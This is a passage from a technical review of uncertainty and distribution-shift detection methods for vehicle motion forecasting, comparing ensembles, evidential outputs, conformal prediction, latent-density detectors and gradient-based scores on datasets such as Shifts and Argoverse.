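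To test detection, Filos and colleagues collected, for each method, 50 scenes that led to a crash and looked at the score four seconds before impact. The variance across networks was a useful warning, but the single model's negative log-likelihood was not. Each score came from a different planner with its own crashes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the score. In an extended version, the vehicle requests help from an expert when the variance exceeds a threshold, then learns from the expert's driving. More demonstrations raised its success rate on the hardest tasks, though the method can forget what it learned earlier.

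### The adaptation to Shifts

Malinin and colleagues adapted robust imitative planning to forecast other vehicles and used it as the baseline for their Shifts dataset. In an ensemble of five networks, each network samples ten possible paths for a vehicle, then computes the log density of all 50 paths. A path's confidence score is the average of its five log densities. The system keeps the five highest-scoring paths and converts their scores into weights that sum to one.

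The uncertainty for the whole forecast is minus the average confidence of those five paths:

$$U = -\frac{1}{5}\sum_{d=1}^{5}\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ln q_k\bigl(y^{(d)} \mid x\bigr).$$

This formula discards the variance that the original method used as its shift score. If two networks both give a path a log density of −5, the average is −5 and the variance is 0. If one gives it 0 and the other −10, the average and $U$ stay the same, but the variance is 25.

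With a single network ($K = 1$), $U$ mostly measures how narrow the network's forecast is. The network samples a path from its forecast and computes the density of that path, which is high when the spread is small. This baseline is therefore close to the simple confidence score that failed to distinguish the T-junction from the bend.

### Detection close to chance

Malinin and colleagues found that these scores barely separate Moscow from the shifted test cities. For the recurrent model, the AUROC was 52.8 per cent with one network and 52.1 per cent with five. For the imitative model, it was 51.8 per cent with one and 50.9 per cent with five. In the rows marked "dropout", they also kept dropout on in each network.

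| Forecaster | One network | Three networks | Five networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 52.8 | 51.3 | 52.1 |
| Recurrent, dropout | 53.7 | 53.0 | 53.2 |
| Imitative | 51.8 | 51.1 | 50.9 |
| Imitative, dropout | 51.5 | 51.1 | 50.9 |

No other variant scored above 54.5 per cent on the test set. On the development set, several recurrent ensembles scored below 50 per cent, with a low of 46.7, so their predicted uncertainty tended to be slightly lower for scenes from the new cities than for those from Moscow.

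Yet the same scores help to predict forecast error. The area under the retention curve measures how well uncertainty ranks forecasts by error. For five recurrent networks, it is 10.6, compared with about 32.6 for a random order (half the mean corrected NLL). For one network, it is 12.9, compared with 34.0 for a random order. The extra networks therefore improved both the forecasts and their ranking, even though they didn't help to detect shift. With the imitative model, five networks ranked the forecasts no better than one.

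Malinin and colleagues suggest that detection may be poor because all the data has large aleatoric uncertainty. This fits how $U$ works, since a busy Moscow junction can score higher than a quiet street in Tel Aviv.

Another possible explanation is that $U$ averages the networks' confidence and ignores their disagreement. The weather results in the same paper support this explanation. Disagreement detected shift better than total uncertainty did, both for temperature forecasts and for precipitation types, where its AUROC was 83 to 84 per cent, against 66 to 67 for total uncertainty. However, the weather models were ensembles of ten sets of decision trees on tabular data, which may extrapolate differently from neural networks.

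One variant of the baseline gives some evidence against this explanation. It subtracts the standard deviation from the mean when it combines the log densities, so disagreement between networks lowers the confidence of a path. With five networks, its AUROC on the test set was 51.4 per cent for the recurrent design and 51.2 per cent for the imitative one. But this score still includes the mean, which may outweigh the disagreement. Computing the variance used by Filos and colleagues from the 250 log densities the baseline already produces would be a more direct test. Malinin and colleagues report no such result for motion forecasting.

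The networks may also make the same mistakes, because they have the same design and learned from the same Moscow scenes. Malinin and colleagues argue that an ensemble partly cancels out misleading patterns because each network learns different ones, but it can't cancel out a pattern that all of them learn.

The city labels contribute to the problem too, because a parked car in a new city is easy to forecast. They probably aren't the whole explanation, since average errors were 24 to 40 per cent higher in the test cities but the scores hardly changed. A small share of the vehicles may have caused most of that rise.

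### Evidential forecasts

Marvi, Rist and colleagues (2025), in *Evidential Uncertainty Estimation for Multi-Modal Trajectory Prediction*, estimate both kinds of uncertainty in a single run of HiVT. Where an ordinary forecaster outputs a mean and a spread for each coordinate, theirs outputs four numbers, $\gamma$, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which describe a distribution over possible means and variances. The best estimate of the position is $\gamma$, and the two uncertainties are

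$$U_{\text{aleatoric}} = \frac{\beta}{\alpha - 1}, \qquad U_{\text{epistemic}} = \frac{\beta}{(\alpha - 1)\,\nu}.$$

The epistemic variance is the aleatoric variance divided by $\nu$, which acts like a count of the observations behind the estimate. If the aleatoric variance is 1 square metre, the epistemic variance is 0.1 square metres when $\nu$ is 10 and 10 square metres when $\nu$ is 0.1.

The path weights work in a similar way. The network outputs a positive number $\alpha_k$ for each of the $K$ paths, and the weight of a path is its share of the total. The uncertainty about the weights is $K / \sum_k \alpha_k$. At a junction with two exits, the values (10, 10) and (1, 1) both give each exit a weight of one half, but the uncertainty is 0.1 for the first pair and 1 for the second. A network that learned to output low values in unfamiliar scenes could distinguish a familiar junction with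 two equally likely exits from an unfamiliar one.

Training doesn't guarantee this, because the loss penalises large values of $\nu$ and $\alpha$ for wrong forecasts only on training scenes. In an unfamiliar scene, $\nu$ is extrapolated, just like the spread of an ordinary forecaster. Marvi and colleagues found higher uncertainty in sparse regions of the latent space, which is encouraging, but they tested the method on ordinary Argoverse scenes and not on labelled shifts. Their final score for a road user also adds the aleatoric and epistemic variances, so an open junction can still raise it.

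Their comparison on Argoverse 2 includes a deep ensemble and dropout, both applied to HiVT. To make the comparison fairer, they clustered the 30 paths from repeated runs and used each cluster's average. The retention area in the table uses the ADE weighted by path probability. Because this area also falls when forecasts improve, the last column shows it divided by the mean error.

| Method | Mean weighted ADE | Retention area | Area divided by error |
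|---|---|---|---|
| HiVT's own spread | 2.91 | 1.13 | 0.39 |
| Error regression | 2.91 | 1.09 | 0.37 |
| Dropout | 3.44 | 1.30 | 0.38 |
| Deep ensemble | 3.20 | 1.19 | 0.37 |
| Evidential positions | 2.87 | 1.09 | 0.38 |
| Evidential positions and weights | 2.98 | 1.16 | 0.39 |

After this adjustment, all the methods rank errors about equally well. The evidential method's advantages are its accuracy and speed. Its minADE was 0.83 metres, compared with 0.91 for the ensemble and 1.06 for HiVT. It took 5.6 milliseconds per forecast, almost nine times faster than the methods that need several runs.

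### Training uncertainty to follow error

Kose, Krishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Multimodal Trajectory Prediction via Error Aligned Uncertainty Optimization*, added a term to the training loss that rewards certainty about accurate forecasts and uncertainty about inaccurate ones. It sorts training forecasts into four groups, by whether the error is low (L) or high (H) and whether the network is certain (C) or uncertain (U). The extra loss is

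$$L = -\ln \frac{n_{LC} + n_{HU}}{n_{LC} + n_{LU} + n_{HC} + n_{HU}}.$$

The loss is about 0.36 when 70 of 100 forecasts fall into the two desired groups, and zero when all 100 do. Counts don't change smoothly with the network's weights, so the method replaces the counts with smooth functions of error and certainty. The final version also counts accurate, certain forecasts three times.

On Shifts, this raised the correlation between uncertainty and error for the recurrent network from 0.48 to 0.57. It also raised the AUROC for telling accurate forecasts from inaccurate ones, with a limit of 1.6 metres, from 76 to 81 per cent. Even the earlier 76 per cent was far above the 53 per cent that Malinin and colleagues found when they used a score of the same form to detect shift.

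The extra loss might help a better-trained network less. The recurrent network's mean weighted ADE was 1.46 metres with the extra loss, but Malinin and colleagues had reported 1.11 metres on their development set and 1.16 on their test set for the same design without it. Kose and colleagues didn't measure how well the new uncertainty score detects shifted scenes. It might be worse at this, because a score that follows error closely should be low for vehicles that are easy to predict, even in a new city.

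### A Bayesian last layer

Hossain, Teusch and Müller (2026), in *SPARC*, proposed a way to estimate epistemic uncertainty without running a network several times. They forecast human body poses, and their main dataset, Human3.6M, consists of indoor motion-capture recordings. None of their nine tests involves traffic, so the method's value for driving is unknown.

The method treats only the last, linear layer of the network as uncertain. Let $\phi(x)$ be the vector that enters this layer. For each future time step, the method computes

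$$\kappa(x) = 1 + \phi(x)^{\top}\Lambda^{-1}\phi(x), \qquad \Lambda = \lambda_0 I + \sum_i \phi(x_i)\,\phi(x_i)^{\top},$$

where the sum runs over the training data and $\lambda_0$ is a small positive constant. The matrix $\Lambda$ records how often and how strongly the training vectors point in each direction. Suppose 1,000 of them are (1, 0), 10 are (0, 1), and $\lambda_0$ is 1. Then $\kappa$ is 1.001 for another (1, 0), 1.09 for another (0, 1), and 10.1 for (0, 10). The forecast's covariance is multiplied by $\kappa$, which widens the forecast without changing the correlations between joints.

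On Human3.6M, the 10 per cent of samples with the highest $\kappa$ had 1.79 times the average error, and removing them reduced the average by about 9 per cent. Hossain and colleagues warn that $\kappa$ depends on the learned features and is not a universal shift detector. Applying $\kappa$ to a driving forecaster would also take more work, because the formula assumes one mean forecast and a driving forecaster returns several weighted paths.

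### What conformal prediction guarantees

SPARC also uses conformal prediction, which adjusts the width of a forecast so that it contains the truth at a chosen rate. The developer takes $n$ held-out samples that played no part in training and divides each error by the predicted spread:

$$s_i = \frac{|y_i - \mu(x_i)|}{\sigma(x_i)}.$$

For a target rate of $1 - \alpha$, the developer sets $\hat{s}$ to the $k$-th smallest of these ratios, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. The new interval is $\mu(x) \pm \hat{s}\,\sigma(x)$. With 99 samples and a target of 95 per cent, $\hat{s}$ is the 95th smallest ratio.

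The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the old and new samples is equally likely. The ratio for a new sample is then equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks, so it is no larger than $\hat{s}$ with a probability of at least 95 per cent. This holds even if the forecaster is poor, though the intervals may then be too wide to be useful. The guarantee is only an average over all samples. If 90 per cent of traffic is on straight roads and the rest is at junctions, the intervals could contain the truth 99 per cent of the time on straight roads and only 59 per cent of the time at junctions, and the overall rate would still be 95 per cent.

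Distribution shift breaks exchangeability. Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution, $\hat{s}$ is 1.96, and the errors then double in a new city while the predicted spreads stay the same. The intervals contain the true value only about 67 per cent of the time. Their width doesn't change, so the vehicle gets no sign of the problem until it observes the real futures.

Hossain and colleagues shuffled the test samples before using 512 for calibration and another 1,024 for evaluation, which makes the two groups exchangeable. Exchangeability is not assured once a car leaves the city where its developer calibrated it, so the researchers describe the intervals as an empirical calibration with no unconditional guarantee when the distribution shifts.

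### Post-hoc use and retraining

Several of these methods can leave a finished forecaster unchanged, but they need different things from the developer.

| Method | Post-hoc? | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of one forecast | Yes | Nothing beyond the forecast |
| Dropout | Yes, if the network trained with dropout | Several runs per scene |
| Deep ensemble | Yes, if the original alone supplies the forecasts | Training and running more networks |
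| Evidential forecast | No | New outputs and a new training loss |
| Error-aligned loss | No | Retraining with the extra loss |
| Bayesian last layer | Yes, if the last layer is linear | One pass over the training data |
| Conformal prediction | Yes | Held-out data from the setting of use |

An ensemble is post-hoc only if the planner keeps using the original network's forecasts and the other networks only help compute the score. Averaging the forecasts of all the networks may improve accuracy, but it changes the forecasts the planner receives. Kose and colleagues suggest that their loss could also be used to adjust a network after training, but leave this to future work.

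Wiederer and colleagues consider repeated runs too computationally demanding for real-time driving. They instead use a Gaussian mixture and an error-regression network, both of which take the encoder's latent features as input.

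## Detectors that read the model's internal features

Before a forecaster predicts a path, its encoder turns each road user's surroundings into a vector. If a scene is unlike the training data, its vector may land where few training vectors lie, even when the forecast has a high confidence score. A detector can therefore fit a probability density to the training vectors and flag scenes whose vectors fall where the density is low.

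### A density over latent features

Wiederer and colleagues froze a trained HiVT encoder, which returns 128 numbers per road user, and fitted a Gaussian mixture to the vectors from the Moscow training scenes. This mixture describes latent vectors, unlike the one in the decoder, which describes future positions. The shift score of a vector $h$ is its negative log density:

$$s(h) = -\ln \sum_{c=1}^{6} \rho_c\,\mathcal{N}(h;\ m_c,\ S_c).$$

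Each of the six components has a weight $\rho_c$, a centre $m_c$ and a covariance matrix $S_c$. Wiederer and colleagues fitted these by grouping the vectors with a simple clustering algorithm and then running expectation maximization for up to 100 rounds. Each round computes the probability that each component produced each vector, then resets every component's weight, centre and covariance to averages over the vectors, weighted by those probabilities.

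The fitted mixture has 99,078 parameters, which matches a mixture of six components with full 128-by-128 covariance matrices, so it can represent correlations between entries of the feature vector. If two entries nearly always rise together, a vector with one high and the other low gets a high score, even though each value is ordinary by itself.

Suppose instead that the encoder returned a single number. In training, 90 per cent of vehicles drive straight and have values around 0, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The other 10 per cent turn and have values around 10, with a standard deviation of 3.

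| Value | Position | Density | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Centre of the straight group | 0.72 | 0.3 |
| 1.25 | 2.5 standard deviations from that centre | 0.032 | 3.5 |
| 10 | Centre of the turning group | 0.013 | 4.3 |
| 25 | 5 standard deviations from the turning centre | 0.00000005 | 16.8 |

A density score easily flags the value 25, but it does not separate cases that are rare in the training data from cases that are absent from it. A typical turning car gets a higher anomaly score than a vehicle driving straight with a value of 1.25, even though 1.25 is unusual for driving straight, because turning cars are rarer and their values are more spread out.

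A change in one of the 128 entries is also easy to miss. For a single Gaussian with independent entries, moving one entry of every shifted vector by two standard deviations would give an AUROC of about 86 per cent if that were the only entry. With all 128 entries, the AUROC falls to about 57 per cent, because the other 127 add random variation to the score with a standard deviation of about 8, while the shift adds only 2 on average.

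The mixture scores each road user separately, so a developer who wants one score per scene has to combine them. Taking the highest score can cause many false alarms in busy scenes. If the threshold flags 5 per cent of familiar road users and their scores are independent, it will flag 79 per cent of familiar scenes with 30 road users. In work on adapting forecasters to new places, Wang and colleagues describe another option, an attention layer that condenses all the road users' vectors into one vector of fixed length.

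### Kernel densities, boundaries and random cuts

De Vita and colleagues fitted three older detectors to HiVT's latent features as baselines. The detectors achieved AUROCs between 53 and 71 per cent on Argoverse, and none of them changes the forecaster.

Kernel density estimation places a small bump of probability on every training vector and averages the bumps. It makes no assumption about the number or shape of the groups, but it must compare each new vector with all the stored ones. With one vector for each of the 388,406 Shifts training scenes, each score requires computing about 50 million differences, compared with about 100,000 multiplications for the mixture's six covariance matrices.

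A one-class support vector machine learns a boundary that encloses most of the training vectors and scores a new vector by how far outside the boundary it lies. This method also compares new vectors with stored ones. Because both methods scale badly, De Vita and colleagues left them out of their driving simulator tests.

An isolation forest cuts the feature space at random values of random entries until each training vector is alone. A vector far from the others usually takes fewer cuts to isolate, so a shorter path means a higher score. The method is fast, but every cut lies within the range of the training data. If the largest training value of an entry is 16, then 17 and 250 fall on the same side of every cut and get the same score.

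### Spectral-normalized Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process predicts from the similarity between a new input and the training inputs, and its variance grows where no training input is similar. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) introduced the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), which replaces a neural network's output layer with an approximate Gaussian process. SNGP also uses spectral normalization to limit how much the weights can stretch distances in each residual layer, which adds its result to its input. Both changes affect training, so the original method is not post-hoc.

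Pustynnikov and Eremeev (2021), in *Estimating Uncertainty For Vehicle Motion Prediction on Yandex Shifts Dataset*, adapted it for their entry in the Shifts challenge, which came second. They left their forecaster alone and trained another encoder separately. On top of this encoder they put one spectrally normalized layer and a Gaussian process, which learned to forecast a single path. For an encoder vector $d$, the score is

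$$U = \Phi^{\top}\hat\Sigma\,\Phi, \qquad \Phi = \sqrt{2/D}\,\cos(b - Wd).$$

The $D = 2{,}048$ cosines have random, fixed weights $W$ and offsets $b$. The dot product of two vectors of these cosines approximates the similarity $\exp(-r^2 / 2l^2)$, which falls with the distance $r$ between the corresponding encoder vectors. The paper uses $l = 20$, which gives a similarity of 0.61 at $r = 20$ and 0.01 at $r = 60$. The matrix $\hat\Sigma$ is small in directions common among the training vectors, much like the matrix in the Bayesian last layer of Hossain and colleagues.

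The score rose with forecast error on the development set, and Pustynnikov and Eremeev conclude that their model can detect out-of-distribution examples. But the score's AUROC on the Shifts evaluation set was 54.0 per cent, which gives that conclusion little support. They also found the method hard to tune because it is sensitive to batch size and the amount of data.

The finite number of random cosines may contribute to this. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, trained an SNGP on a one-dimensional example with a gap in the data. The uncertainty in the gap was wide with 1,000 training points, but with a million it was as narrow as where there was data. This happens because a finite number of cosines amounts to a linear model with a finite number of weights, and enough data anywhere determines them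 all.

Researchers have since built SNGPs into forecasters themselves, as in *Informed Spectral Normalized Gaussian Processes for Trajectory Prediction* (2024). *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Rule-Regularized Heteroscedastic Deep Classification* (2025) rebuilds CoverNet, a forecaster that chooses among a fixed set of paths, to estimate aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately. Both methods require the developer to train the forecaster in a new way.

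### Predicting the forecast's own error

Wiederer and colleagues also trained a small network to predict how wrong each forecast would be. It has three layers and 5,712 parameters, and takes the same 128 numbers as input. Its training target is the logarithm of the ADE weighted by path probability, calculated using the recorded futures. The logarithm turns errors of 0.1 and 10 metres into −2.3 and 2.3, so a few very large errors don't dominate training.

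*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) places this regressor in a line of work called loss prediction, in which an auxiliary network learns to predict the main network's loss. The regressor can be trained without shifted scenes. However, a forecaster usually makes smaller errors on its own training scenes than on new ones, so a regressor trained on those same scenes may underestimate the errors on new ones.

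### Novelty and difficulty on Shifts

Wiederer and colleagues compared five scores on the same HiVT forecaster. The table adds random orderings for comparison. Lower retention areas are better.

| Score | AUROC for shift | Retention area, all | Retention area, Moscow | Retention area, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent mixture | 56.8% | 0.440 | 0.436 | 0.462 |
| Error regressor | 52.3% | 0.232 | 0.222 | 0.272 |
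| SNGP | 52.6% | 0.265 | 0.253 | 0.316 |
| Predicted spread | 50.3% | 0.244 | 0.232 | 0.293 |
| Average path confidence | 54.6% | 0.440 | 0.421 | 0.525 |
| Random order | 50% | 0.536 | 0.516 | 0.617 |

A perfect ordering of all scenes would give an area of 0.190. The regressor closes 88 per cent of the gap between random and perfect ordering, and the mixture closes 28 per cent. The mixture detects shift best of the five, but it beats average path confidence by only 2.2 points, and all five perform close to chance. De Vita and colleagues later reached 71 per cent using gradients from a decoder on the same encoder.

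The regressor could predict errors well and still detect the shift weakly, because average error is only 20 per cent higher in the shifted scenes, while errors within each group vary far more than that. If the logarithm of the error were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, a score equal to the true error would have an AUROC of about 55 per cent. A score that tracks difficulty alone therefore can't separate the cities well on this dataset.

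The regressor also ranks errors about as well in the shifted scenes from new cities as in Moscow, with retention areas of 44 and 43 per cent of the random value. From the argument for a separate novelty score, one would expect a larger difference. However, retention area measures only how well the errors are ranked, not whether the predicted sizes are right. A regressor that predicted half the true error for every vehicle in Tel Aviv would rank them just as well, but a planner that used the predicted distances would leave too little room.

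For a car that has to decide which forecasts to distrust, the regressor is clearly the more useful module on these results.

Running both the mixture and the regressor adds only 0.14 milliseconds. The mixture takes 0.05 milliseconds on a CPU, and the regressor takes 0.09 on a GPU.

### The effect of the encoder and the number of components

For the Shifts challenge, Wiederer and colleagues trained another version of the forecaster with the spread fixed at one metre. A mixture fitted to its encoder's features reached an AUROC of 59.3 per cent. The gain of 2.5 points is larger than the mixture's lead over average path confidence, so how the encoder was trained matters at least as much here as the choice of score. They don't explain the gain. One possibility is that a forecaster with a fixed spread can't lower its loss by widening the spread for difficult vehicles, so its features represent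 position in more detail.

With a fixed spread, the forecast no longer shows how precise each position is. A developer with a finished forecaster would also have to retrain it.

Both AUROCs may be slightly optimistic, since Wiederer and colleagues chose the six components using labelled shifted scenes. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) instead chose between 32 and 64 components with the Bayesian information criterion. It rewards a good fit to the training vectors and penalises extra parameters, so it can be computed without shifted scenes. But the number of components it selects may not be the best for detecting shift.

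### Feature collapse

A density detector fails if the encoder gives an unfamiliar scene nearly the same vector as a familiar one. This is called feature collapse, and ordinary training does nothing to prevent it. Suppose that in the training city, the map's labels for lane priority never improved a forecast, because the tracks already showed who would yield. The loss is the same whether the encoder keeps the labels or drops them. If it drops them, a junction in a new city with the opposite priority rule gets a vector close to those seen in training, so the detector assigns it a high density even though the forecast is wrong.

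Van Amersfoort and colleagues show the effect with two groups of points in a plane. An unconstrained network trained to tell the groups apart squeezed the plane onto a line, since one direction is enough for that task. It mapped a point far from both groups to the same place as the training data.

They also tested whether two Gaussian process models trained on one set of images, CIFAR-10, could detect images from another, SVHN. The AUROCs were 49.8 and 87.6 per cent without a constraint on the encoder, and 95.9 and 95.8 per cent with one. The constrained models also used a different network design, so the constraint may not account for the whole gain. All four versions were over 93 per cent accurate on CIFAR-10 images, so a developer can't find feature collapse by checking accuracy.

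The constraint requires distances between vectors to stay within fixed multiples of the distances between inputs:

$$a\,\lVert x - x' \rVert \;\le\; \lVert h(x) - h(x') \rVert \;\le\; b\,\lVert x - x' \rVert, \qquad a > 0.$$

The lower bound rules out collapse, and the upper bound keeps the encoder smooth. Residual layers, which compute $x + g(x)$, satisfy both if spectral normalization keeps $g$ from stretching distances by more than a factor $c < 1$. Then $g$ can cancel or add at most a share $c$ of the distance between two inputs, so each layer scales that distance by a factor between $1 - c$ and $1 + c$. The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With $c = 0.5$ and four layers, the final distance is between 0.06 and 5.1 times the original.

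Keeping different inputs apart in the feature space is hard for a motion forecaster because its encoder compresses the input so much. In the Shifts experiments, one road user's track alone has 25 time steps with seven numbers each, or 175 numbers, and the encoder has to represent the track, the neighbours and the lanes with 128. No continuous function can keep all inputs distinct under that compression. The developer can only try to preserve the differences that matter, and it is hard to specify in advance which ones will matter in unfamiliar scenes. Pustynnikov and Eremeev's SNGP was limited further because they normalized only the layer they added, which could not recover anything the encoder had already discarded.

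*Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (2026) constrains the encoder for the same reason, but this remedy requires retraining. If the forecaster is already trained, a developer can instead fit the density to an earlier layer, or add a few numbers taken directly from the input, such as lane priority or the curvature of the road ahead.

*Interpretable Self-Aware Neural Networks for Robust Trajectory Prediction* (2022) separates three possible sources of epistemic uncertainty: the road user's past behaviour, the road structure and the social context. An unusual road can therefore be detected even when the traffic is ordinary. The method needs only one run and no shifted training data, but it must be built into the forecaster from the start.

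### Newer densities and a test against the output

A Gaussian mixture may be too crude a description of the training vectors. *REDOUBT* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with flow matching, in which a network learns to move points gradually from a simple distribution to the distribution of the training vectors. To score a new vector, the detector moves it back to the simple distribution, calculates the density there and corrects for how much the space expanded or contracted along the way.

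The detector was tested on the encoders of four learned planners, using the nuPlan dataset. The rarer half of the dataset's 73 scenario types, about 5 per cent of the data, served as shifted scenes. The table gives average AUROCs for recorded driving and for simulation in which other road users react to the car.

| Score | Recorded driving | Reactive simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture | 74.0% | 75.7% |
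| Distance to nearest training vectors | 75.7% | 75.7% |
| Flow matching alone | 83.2% | 80.8% |
| Flow matching and planner confidence | 85.2% | 82.1% |

Flow matching beats the mixture even without the planner's confidence, but the full method still misses 55 per cent of shifted scenes in recorded driving at a threshold that accepts 95 per cent of familiar ones. The mixture does far better here than its 57 per cent on Shifts, probably because the labels mark rare manoeuvres and situations instead of cities. Pustynnikov and Eremeev found that their encoder's vectors formed clear groups by type of motion, so unusual manoeuvres should be easier to detect than new cities with a density over such vectors.

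Advani and colleagues tested whether a detector needs internal features, using VAD, a network that plans a car's path from camera images. Gaussian mixtures on VAD's image features and bird's-eye-view features were almost useless for predicting bad plans, with AUROCs of 50.0 and 52.6 per cent. A small network trained on VAD's planning features predicted whether the average error would exceed two metres with an AUROC of 86.8 per cent. But a similar network that received only the car's own motion, the driving command and the planned path reached 92.4 per cent, and adding the planning features lowered this to 91.7.

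In motion forecasting, the model's output may be nearly as informative as its internal features. In the comparison by Wiederer and colleagues, the predicted spread has a retention area of 0.244 without extra training, close to the 0.232 of the regressor that uses latent features. They did not test a regressor given only the forecast and the recent track, so the comparison does not show how much the latent features add.

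Advani and colleagues also found that a monitor can score highly by making an easy distinction. The network trained on planning features predicted heading errors with an AUROC of 91.0 per cent, but the driving command alone gave 79.5 per cent, because heading errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads. Within sharp turns, every monitor performed close to chance. An error regressor on Shifts could similarly get much of its score by telling parked cars from moving ones, and a retention curve for moving vehicles alone would show how much.

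## Detectors that use gradients of a self-supervised task

The latent Gaussian mixture barely separates Moscow from new cities on the Shifts data. Another approach gives a network a self-supervised task, one whose correct answer the vehicle has already recorded, so nobody has to label the data. The simplest task is to copy the observed track. De Vita and colleagues instead have a network forecast the second half of the track from the first, and score the scene by a gradient of the loss.

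### Copying the observed track

An autoencoder consists of an encoder that compresses a track $X$ into a few numbers and a decoder that rebuilds the track from them. The shift score is the reconstruction error $\lVert X - \hat X \rVert^2$, where $\hat X$ is the rebuilt track. A few numbers can hold only the patterns common in training, so an unfamiliar track should have a large reconstruction error.

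This works to some extent on driving data. In *A Benchmark for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectories*, Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues (2022) replayed recorded Argoverse traffic while a person steered one car with a keyboard, normally in 80 sequences and abnormally in another 80. The abnormal driving included tailgating, leaving the road and driving against the traffic. Three autoencoders trained on ordinary Argoverse tracks reached AUROCs of 75 to 77 per cent. But an untrained rule that measures how far the car deviates from a straight line at its initial velocity came close, at 72 per cent. Giving the autoencoder the neighbouring vehicles or the map hardly changed the result, even though driving on the wrong side is abnormal only in relation to the road.

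An earlier experiment on a simulated two-lane highway had worse results. In *Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectories for Automated Driving*, Wiederer, Bouazizi and colleagues (2021) trained their models on just 80 normal sequences. An autoencoder that copied one track at a time scored 56 per cent, while the constant-velocity rule scored 83 per cent. Another autoencoder, which took all vehicles as input, scored 69 per cent with two vehicles on the road and 52 per cent with four, although the extra two did nothing unusual. Adding those two vehicles lowered the score of a kernel density fitted to the same kind of encoder's features only from 92 to 89 per cent.

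### Familiar tracks that are hard to copy

Reconstruction error measures how hard a track is to reconstruct, which depends on its complexity as well as its novelty. Suppose an autoencoder compresses a car's positions along a lane after one, two and three seconds to a single number, and its decoder multiplies that number by (1, 2, 3). This suits training data in which most cars hold a steady speed. A car that brakes gently and reaches 10, 18 and 24 metres has an error of 2.3 metres. A car at 60 metres per second, four times faster than any in training, has an error of zero, because (60, 120, 180) is a multiple of (1, 2, 3).

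In *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, Bouman and Heskes (2025) show that linear autoencoders can fail in this way and that nonlinear ones also perfectly reconstruct some anomalies far from the normal data. The opposite mistake, a high error on a normal sample, is also common. In *ARES* (2022), a reconstruction error of 0.06 was high for normal samples of some classes and low for others. *ARES* therefore compares each sample's error with the errors of its nearest training samples. An error of 0.1 counts as abnormal if the neighbours average 0.02, but as normal if they average 0.06.

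Other generative models have the same weakness. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, attribute misleading likelihoods to the excessive influence of input complexity, and correct the score with an estimate of that complexity. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, study diffusion models, which learn to remove random noise from an input. For the best possible denoiser, they split the difference in average error between shifted and familiar inputs into two parts:

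$$\text{error gap} = \underbrace{V_{\text{shifted}} - V_{\text{familiar}}}_{\text{difference in difficulty}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert D_{\text{familiar}} - D_{\text{shifted}} \rVert^2}_{\text{mismatch}}.$$

Here $V$ is the error that remains when an ideal denoiser is applied to its own data, and $D$ is the output of each ideal denoiser on the shifted inputs. The mismatch between the outputs is never negative, but the difference in $V$ can be. Suppose familiar values have a standard deviation of 2 metres, shifted values have a standard deviation of 0.5 metres around the same mean, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 metre. Then $V$ is 0.8 for the familiar data and 0.2 for the shifted data, and the mismatch is 0.45. The gap is therefore −0.15, so the detector rates the shifted inputs as more familiar than the training data. This could happen when a forecaster trained on varied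 city traffic is used in a town where all the traffic is moving slowly in a queue.

### Forecasting the past

De Vita and colleagues use forecasting instead of copying as the self-supervised task. A vehicle has to wait three seconds to check a forecast of the next three seconds, but it can immediately check a forecast that starts and ends in the past. The procedure on Argoverse is as follows.

1. Split the 20 observed positions into ten early and ten late ones.
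2. Stretch both halves by linear interpolation. The early half becomes 20 positions long, the length the encoder expects, and the late half becomes 30 positions long, the length of an ordinary forecast.
3. Run the frozen encoder on the early half and the surroundings to get a latent vector.
4. Train a new decoder to forecast the late half from that vector. It has the same design as the original decoder, returns a Gaussian mixture, and learns by minimising the NLL. Nothing else changes during training.
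5. On the road, compute this loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{past}}$ for the late half that the vehicle has just observed, and then its gradient with respect to $h$, the vector that enters the decoder's last layer.

The shift score is the length of that gradient:

$$S = \left\lVert \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{past}}}{\partial h} \right\rVert_2.$$

The detector uses the gradient only to measure how strongly the loss would respond to a small change in $h$, and it doesn't update any weights. On Shifts, the halves have 12 and 13 positions, and the method stretches both to 25.

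Stretching ten positions to twenty divides the same path into nineteen steps instead of nine. Each step shrinks to about 47 per cent of its original length, so a car moving at 10 metres per second appears to move at 4.7. The frozen encoder was trained on tracks at their real speeds, so even familiar scenes now differ somewhat from its training data, and the new decoder has to learn to compensate.

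### When loss and gradient disagree

A single Gaussian in two dimensions shows why the gradient can contain information that the loss does not. If the forecast has mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$, and the true position is a distance $e$ from the mean, then

$$\mathcal{L} = \ln(2\pi\sigma^2) + \frac{e^2}{2\sigma^2}, \qquad \left\lVert \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \mu} \right\rVert = \frac{e}{\sigma^2}.$$

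| Forecast | Error $e$ | Spread $\sigma$ | Loss | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident, slightly wrong | 0.5 m | 0.2 m | 1.74 | 12.5 |
| Vague, further off | 1 m | 1 m | 2.34 | 1 |
| Parked car, error as expected | 0.07 m | 0.05 m | −3.15 | 28 |

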